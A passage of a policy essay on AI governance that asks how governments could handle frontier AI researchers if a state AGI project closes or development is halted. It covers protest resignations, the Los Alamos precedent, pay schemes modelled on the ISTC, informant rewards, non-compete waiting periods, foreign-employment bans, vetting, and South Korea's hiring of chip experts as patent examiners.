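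That sum would pay for about 670 years of work at $300,000 a year, or about 156 years at Anthropic's average cost per employee, if LawZero spent nothing on chips. LawZero could employ a few dozen researchers for several years, but not thousands. Most people who followed Bengio's advice would need to find jobs elsewhere, and those with families or visa constraints might not be able to.

It is also easy to overestimate how common these departures are, because journalists write about researchers who resign with a warning and seldom about the hundreds who stay. A survey gives a somewhat better idea of how common objections might be. In 2019, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published at two top AI conferences what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About 31%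 said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. However, only 17% of the 3,030 people contacted took part, and saying you would resign is easier than resigning. Respondents who worked in the United States also gave its military an average trust score of 0.73 out of 3, about half the score the American public gave.

Many of them might therefore never join a military AGI project. Those who did join would be more comfortable with it than AI researchers in general, so a government should not assume from this survey that its own staff would include objectors.

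### Los Alamos after the war

Most leading scientists at Los Alamos did not need a permanent bomb laboratory to make a living. They could return to universities when the war ended in August 1945, and many were eager to get back to ordinary physics. Robert Oppenheimer resigned as director that autumn, Hans Bethe went back to Cornell, and Enrico Fermi moved to Chicago. The laboratory's staff fell from roughly 3,000 to little more than 1,000 within about a year.

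Some scientists used their freedom to campaign. Scientists at Los Alamos, Chicago and Oak Ridge formed associations that soon joined a national federation, now the Federation of American Scientists. They fought the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have allowed military officers to run the new atomic energy agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the bill at first, so scientists did not all share the same position. The younger scientists went to Washington, talked to legislators and journalists, and helped to turn opinion towards a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed an amended version in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over Los Alamos at the start of 1947.

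The new commission went on building bombs even under civilian control. The scientists also wanted international control of atomic weapons, but the plan that the United States took to the United Nations in 1946 failed within a year, as Bengio reminded his readers. A professor with a secure job can lobby against a weapon without risking his livelihood, but he still needs governments to agree.

Wartime staff had found it much harder to speak. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging Truman to consider his moral responsibility in deciding whether to use the bomb, and to give Japan a chance to surrender on published terms first. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the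 authorities made him keep his reasons to himself. Hardly anyone else left for that reason, although many had joined because they feared a German bomb.

A state AGI project could likewise let people leave without letting them explain why. Coxon could describe his fears publicly the same day he resigned, but a researcher bound by a secrecy agreement might be allowed to announce her resignation and not the test result that prompted it. The public would have to decide whether to trust her, and officials who knew the result could dismiss her as a disgruntled former employee.

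Los Alamos recovered from the departures. Norris Bradbury, who had agreed to replace Oppenheimer for six months, stayed for 25 years. He moved some weapons assembly to Albuquerque, recruited younger staff, and persuaded the government to build better housing. Preparations for the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini gave the remaining staff a clear task. By 1948 the laboratory was testing new designs that used nuclear material more efficiently, before the first Soviet test in 1949 made the arms race more urgent.

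Several of those who left came back. Bethe, Fermi and others consulted for the laboratory, and Edward Teller returned in 1949 to press for the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 Bethe argued publicly against building it, but he worked on it after the Korean War began. Scientists who leave, even on principle, may therefore return if the government keeps the laboratory open and a rival appears to be catching up.

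### Who is left to keep the project going

Resignations change the balance of opinion among those who remain. Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. Kokotajlo, who had left, said there was no coordination and that people were "individually giving up". Each departure may have warned the public while leaving the next objector with fewer allies. Lawfare argued that the 2024 departures should alarm outsiders if the people leaving were sincere, but that those people were giving up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem.

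Suppose a project has 300 core researchers, and 100 of them think the work is too dangerous. If half of those 100 leave, along with a tenth of the other 200, the project still has 230 core researchers, but the share who think the work is too dangerous falls from 33% to 22%. Its leaders might hear less dissent at meetings after the strongest objectors have left.

Public money can keep a state AGI project running even if its best researchers leave. Hirschman developed his argument partly from Nigeria's state railway, which kept losing customers to lorries and still didn't improve. The government covered its losses, and the customers most likely to complain had stopped using it. An AGI project with a five-year budget could similarly lose its best researchers without losing any income that year.

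The managers of a state AGI project would have reasons to replace its researchers, and its contractors would still want payment for buildings, power and chips. People in the region would want to keep the jobs. Pete Domenici, a senator for New Mexico from 1973 to 2009, spent much of his career defending the budgets of the state's nuclear laboratories. But local support isn't always enough to save a project. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a large particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it, despite the efforts of the state's representatives.

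A government may also find other suppliers when one company's staff refuse to do the work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Their protest led Google to let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

Managers and contractors could keep a finished model running with far fewer researchers than were needed to build it. They would have more trouble building the next one, because so few people can lead pre-training at that scale. Los Alamos had time to train replacements before it faced a nuclear-armed rival. An AGI project in a close race might fall behind within months, which should give its remaining experts more influence over its leaders. But if AI systems could do most of the research, the leaders might have little need to persuade the experts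 to stay, and those who resigned in protest would lose their access without slowing the work much.

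## Paying, binding and redirecting former staff

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow paid thousands of former Soviet weapons experts a few hundred dollars a month to do civilian research. Some people who want to halt AI development see it as a model for dealing with AI researchers, who cost their employers several hundred times as much.

### What an ISTC for AI would cost

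Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues concerns people who used to do the research that a halt would forbid. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes anyone who breaks the rules. An international body could interview former frontier researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Payment comes up only in the article's commentary, which cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring employment and as a sign that incentives can complement penalties.

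The ISTC is a weak precedent for monitoring, because auditors could not ask what its mostly part-time scientists did for the rest of the year. It is a better guide to pay. A senior scientist could earn about $450 a month for full-time work, while someone who worked four and a half months averaged about $170 a month over the year. The first row of the table uses $300, a round figure between the two. The other rows use the earlier assumption that permitted work under a halt would pay $250,000 a year.

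| Scheme | People | Yearly payment per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants at the ISTC's rate | 5,000 | $3,600 | $18 million |
| Topping up permitted jobs to $500,000 | 5,000 | $250,000 | $1.25 billion |
| A full salary of $500,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Topping up permitted jobs to Anthropic's average cost per employee | 5,000 | $1.03 million | $5.2 billion |
| A full salary of $500,000 for a wider group | 30,000 | $500,000 | $15 billion |

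OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or $18 million about every five hours. The $2.5 billion scheme would cost about 7% of that year's spending, or what Anthropic now spends on its employees in four and a half months. The last row assumes a larger group because the 5,000 figure counts only technical staff at the top companies and may be too low. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier development. Even the scheme in the last row would cost less than half of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

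### Whether a halt would make them cheaper

How much the government must pay former staff depends on what it wants in return. If it only wants to keep them out of illegal projects, a halt should lower the amount considerably, because investors would withdraw, fewer researchers would receive unlawful offers, and those who did would risk prison by accepting. Suppose someone evading the agreement offers a researcher $1 million a year when her permitted job pays $250,000. Topping up her pay to $500,000 would close a third of the gap. By comparison, an ISTC project closed about 8% of the gap between a Russian wage and an Iranian offer. Fear of prison, reluctance to move and conscience would have to outweigh the remaining $500,000.

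Buying the researchers' political support would cost far more than the $2.5 billion-a-year scheme. They would compare the payment with what they earned before the halt, and many also own shares. If a halt cut Anthropic's share price by 40% from its first-day close, the shares promised to its staff would lose about $109 billion. That loss, at one company, equals more than 40 years of spending on the scheme.

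The payments might also have to continue for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, envisages a halt that could last that long, and twenty years at $2.5 billion a year comes to $50 billion. Paying researchers would achieve less once AI systems could do the research without them. Scher points out that a secret project would then need only computing power, so a government might do better to spend the money on finding hidden chips.

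If the state project closes but companies continue frontier work, none of these measures will work on the lead researchers. Someone with a company offer of $1.5 million won't accept $500,000 to stay away from frontier work. The money would achieve more if it went to guards and clearance officers. If 1,000 of them each lost $30,000 a year, making up the difference for two years would cost $60 million and remove much of the reason local people would oppose the closure.

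### Rewards for informers

A government can also pay people to report illegal research. Scher models this on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If an illegal AI project paid a $100 million penalty, the employee who reported it would receive $10 million to $30 million at the same rates, which is at least ten years' pay at $1 million a year.

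High private pay weakens this measure less than it weakens a salary scheme, because the government pays only when a report leads to a penalty, and a secret employer has to worry about every person it hires. The main weakness is in collecting the penalty. A hidden laboratory run by a foreign state would pay nothing, so the reward would have to come from public funds. Scher and colleagues worry that governments may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their own countries. Their draft also offers asylum to informants and their families, which may matter more than money to a researcher whose own government runs the project.

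### Paid waiting periods

A waiting period bars departing employees from joining competitors for some months, usually on full pay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using such terms in Britain, in some cases for a year. A state project could put the same clause in its contracts. Paying 300 core researchers $300,000 each to wait a year would cost the government $90 million. If each of them had a $1.5 million offer elsewhere, they would each lose $1.2 million by waiting, and making up that loss would raise the total cost to $450 million.

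A company that badly wants to hire someone can promise to cover her loss when she arrives. But she would still arrive a year late, and by then others may have discovered much of what she knows. The next table shows how much computing a company could save by learning all of a project's methods, if the project has stopped and the company keeps improving its own methods. It uses the earlier estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

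| Project's lead at closure | Staff join at once | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 times | none | none |
| One year | 3 times | 1.7 times | none |
| Two years | 9 times | 5.2 times | 3 times |

A one-year wait would protect nearly all of a modest project's secrets, but former staff of a project two years ahead would still have a good deal to reveal. The estimate is an average, so a few methods could stay secret for much longer.

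Waiting harms the researcher in ways that pay does not make up for. She may have done nothing wrong, yet she cannot practise her profession, and in a field that changes this fast her skills will become outdated along with the secrets she knows. If she planned to spend two years at the project and then join a company, an uncompensated gap of $1.2 million would amount to a loss of $600,000 for each year of service. Many good candidates would decline the job. The clause might also fail in court if the employer were a contractor in California, which doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so Congress might have to authorise it.

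### Limits on foreign work

The United States has tightened its rules on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments. A decade ago, those with access to the most sensitive intelligence only had to report such jobs for two years after leaving, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* explained. Congress added bans in 2022, after the Project Raven prosecutions. Govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* shows that the law permanently bans former staff from security-related work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, and bans them from such work for any other foreign government for 30 months. Violators can face five years in prison. Agency heads can waive either ban for up to five years at a time. Former staff must also report every such job when they accept it and each year afterwards,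 with no end date.

ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, justifies the restrictions by citing former employees' experience and expertise. This reasoning covers more than secrets, so it also applies to AI researchers, whose general skill may be worth as much to a foreign laboratory as any one method they know.

The law can also cover contractors' staff, so it could apply to a company researcher who had been on loan to an intelligence agency for an AGI project. But it applies only to security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government or an organisation it controls or largely funds. The researcher could legally join a privately financed chatbot company in Beijing under this law, although export controls and her secrecy agreement would limit what she could say there. The law doesn't cover a job with a private company in San Francisco.

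The permanent ban also did not cover people who had already left, because Congress applied it only to those who held a designated post after new regulations were issued. A government that wants similar limits for an AGI project should write them into contracts before the first researcher arrives. If it waits until the project closes, it may be unable to bind the people it most wants to restrict.

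Former members of the armed forces face a similar ban with different penalties. The Pentagon can withhold their pay and benefits and revoke their clearances, according to PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment*. A retired colonel may not want to risk his pension, but a researcher in her thirties with a foreign offer of $1 million a year probably has no military pension to lose. High pay makes any fixed financial penalty less frightening, but it also increases the income she would lose in prison.

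Briefing staff before they leave is a cheaper precaution. A December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to set up briefings that teach departing service members how foreign governments recruit people like them. An AGI project could brief its own departing staff in an afternoon. Such a briefing might have helped the Project Raven recruits, some of whom believed they were taking a defensive job.

With foreign staff, a government may achieve more by making it easier for them to stay. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which Scher and colleagues mention, offered up to 750 American visas to weapons and high-technology experts. Congress could offer residence to foreign researchers whose visas depended on a closed project or on a company that had merged into it. This would cost almost nothing and would help people who might otherwise have to leave the country within weeks of the closure.

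### Secrecy, vetting and surveillance

Secrecy duties are easy to impose because everyone with a clearance has already accepted them, but they can restrict more than secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had not submitted it for review. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. A similar rule would let officials read an AI researcher's papers before publication for the rest of her career, and they could use it to delay a warning that embarrassed them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation of the halt. A state project could make the same exception for reports to an independent inspector.

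Vetting happens before people learn the secrets. Just Security recommends matching it to the damage each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists. Someone who tests unreleased models would face questions about travel, money and contacts abroad, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face continuous checks. The government's clearance guidelines cover financial vulnerability, which would have been a sensible concern about an unpaid Soviet physicist. A researcher with $10 million in shares isn't financially vulnerable but may still leave for a more interesting job.

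California law complicates such checks. An employer that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the employee, obtain written permission and let her request a copy. But one security specialist told senators that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. Just Security suggests that federal officials could keep the sensitive findings and send companies only a recommendation. An employee who never sees the evidence, though, cannot correct a mistake in it, and most of the risk would fall on people with relatives abroad, who make up a large part of the field. Just Security cites a count in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China.

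Proposals for a halt go further by monitoring people after they leave. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracking key researchers' location and affiliation to check that they have not joined a secret project. Article IX of another version of the draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would monitor their "whereabouts" as well as their employment. Scher's list of possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations in which officials pose as illegal employers. He warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

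Surveillance can also make the job problem worse. Suppose a drug company could hire a former frontier researcher only if it let inspectors monitor her computer. It might hire someone else, which would lower *V*, the value of her best lawful alternative, and make an unlawful offer more tempting. Something similar happened in the Soviet closed cities, where the rules confining scientists also kept out employers.

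### Work that uses their skills

A government that pays researchers $500,000 a year could ask for useful work in return. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a way to redirect researchers while their companies keep employing and paying them. Under its proposal, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips into new applications, safety research or projects that make society more resilient if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. High salaries would not prevent this shift, but they would give companies a reason to get as much frontier progress as possible out of the new work. For instance, a method that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes it cheaper to generate data for training the next one.

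Safety research can advance capabilities too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, came partly from researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intended. It later helped make chatbots popular products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Testing models for deception is less likely to make them more capable, though a developer could still use the results to fix a weakness.

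Former frontier researchers would probably find it easiest to switch to the safety work that most resembles their old jobs. Under a halt, someone would need to review their plans before they began. Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk fields register each project in advance, perhaps with automated checks to save time, but he admits that the effects of research are hard to predict.

Staff redirected to safety research would also have a personal interest in its results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes keeping the halt in place until researchers have solved the safety problems. Solving them would let these staff return to their old careers, and their shares might recover too. That gives them a good reason to work hard on safety, but also a reason to declare the problems solved too early, so people with no stake in frontier companies should make that judgment.

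Checking other people's compliance would suit some of them better. Inspectors have to recognise new training methods in other people's code, and people who used to invent such methods should be good at that. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Five resident auditors at each of 100 AI organisations would make 500 jobs, enough for a tenth of the 5,000. Automation may reduce that number, since Scher expects automated code review to be among the best ways of monitoring known organisations. Inspectors would also learn many organisations' secrets, so they would need waiting periods of their own.

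Far more people could work on permitted applications. This work is the safest destination because it makes little use of what researchers know about improving general-purpose models, but it may also be the least attractive to people who spent years trying to build AGI.

### South Korea's retired chip engineers

South Korea has tried redirecting experts whom foreign companies wanted. In March 2023 its patent office, KIPO, hired 30 people from the chip industry, many of them retired, to examine patent applications. About 175 people applied, judging by the figures in Asia Economy's *Judged as a Valuable Opportunity*. That is nearly six for each post, compared with the usual two or three for such jobs. Of the applicants, 150 came from chip companies, and four with experience at foreign firms applied so they could return home. The industry had hoped for a larger scheme, according to Asia Economy's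 *Patent Examiners Severely Insufficient*.

Asia Economy's *Expansion of Hiring Private Retiree Patent Examiners* reports that 22 of the 30 told the office in a survey that they had received offers from foreign companies or had considered moving abroad. This shows that the office hired the kind of people it wanted to keep in the country, but not that all 22 would otherwise have left. The figure combines people who had offers with people who had only thought about moving, and the new examiners were answering their own employer. A useful comparison would be the roughly 145 applicants who were not hired, because if hardly any of them went abroad, the scheme prevented very few departures.

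The office also credited the new examiners with faster work. It processed 11,163 chip patent cases in the first half of 2023, up 15.4% from 9,676 a year earlier. The 30 recruits can hardly have produced the whole increase, since they arrived only in March and the office had begun giving chip applications priority the previous November. In April it also set up a dedicated bureau of 167 people, according to KIPO's *Annual Report 2023*.

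By the end of 2024 the office had hired 67 chip experts and 38 battery experts. It hired 51 more people in February 2025, but only three were in AI, Asia Economy reported. A large AGI project might release far more people than these 156 hires.

Leaks have continued. The intelligence service detected 107 cases of industrial technology leaking abroad between 2021 and 2025, 40 of them involving chips, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). The total includes years before the scheme began and does not show whether the people involved had retired. South Korea was also tightening its controls, which makes the scheme's effect harder to isolate. In 2022 it planned a register of engineers in 12 industries to monitor their travel, as KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* reported. A broader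 espionage law took effect in September 2026, according to Moon's *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft* (2026).

An engineer near the end of his career may welcome a respected public job that pays less than a foreign company would, but a 30-year-old AI researcher who took one would give up decades of higher pay. The Korean recruits have fixed-term contracts and, as patent examiners, read applications before they are published. A recruit who later joined a foreign rival could therefore take more knowledge with him than he had when he retired.

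### Matching the measures to the restraint

If a government closes only its own project, private companies will hire most of the researchers. The government's main concern is then what they reveal to their new employers, so it needs secrecy duties and, if the project was well ahead of the companies, a paid waiting period. Both are easier to justify in this case because they can be narrow. Officials could lift the secrecy duty for each method once companies had discovered it, and let a researcher start work early if she had never known the important methods. Compensation can go to the support staff.

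Under a national ban, the most dangerous job offer comes from abroad. A waiting period before a researcher joins a domestic competitor has no purpose, and limits on foreign work matter much more. In the earlier example, the researcher could earn $350,000 in permitted work under a national ban, compared with $250,000 under a halt, while a foreign laboratory offered her $1 million. Limits alone would leave her with a large loss that she could recover by breaking the law. Raising her domestic pay to $500,000 would cost the government $150,000 a year and still leave her with half of the foreign offer, so the government would also need to give her work she finds interesting.

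Waiting periods would achieve least under a halt. They protect secrets only because other researchers catch up in the meantime, and a successful halt would prevent that. A method that was a year ahead when the halt began might still be nearly a year ahead a decade later, and someone building a secret project would want it just as much. The Soviet designers' knowledge slowly went out of date after they left their institutes, but an AI researcher's might not. She would need lawful work she was willing to do for years, and the government would have to fund it before the halt began, because she would lose her salary for frontier work on the first day.
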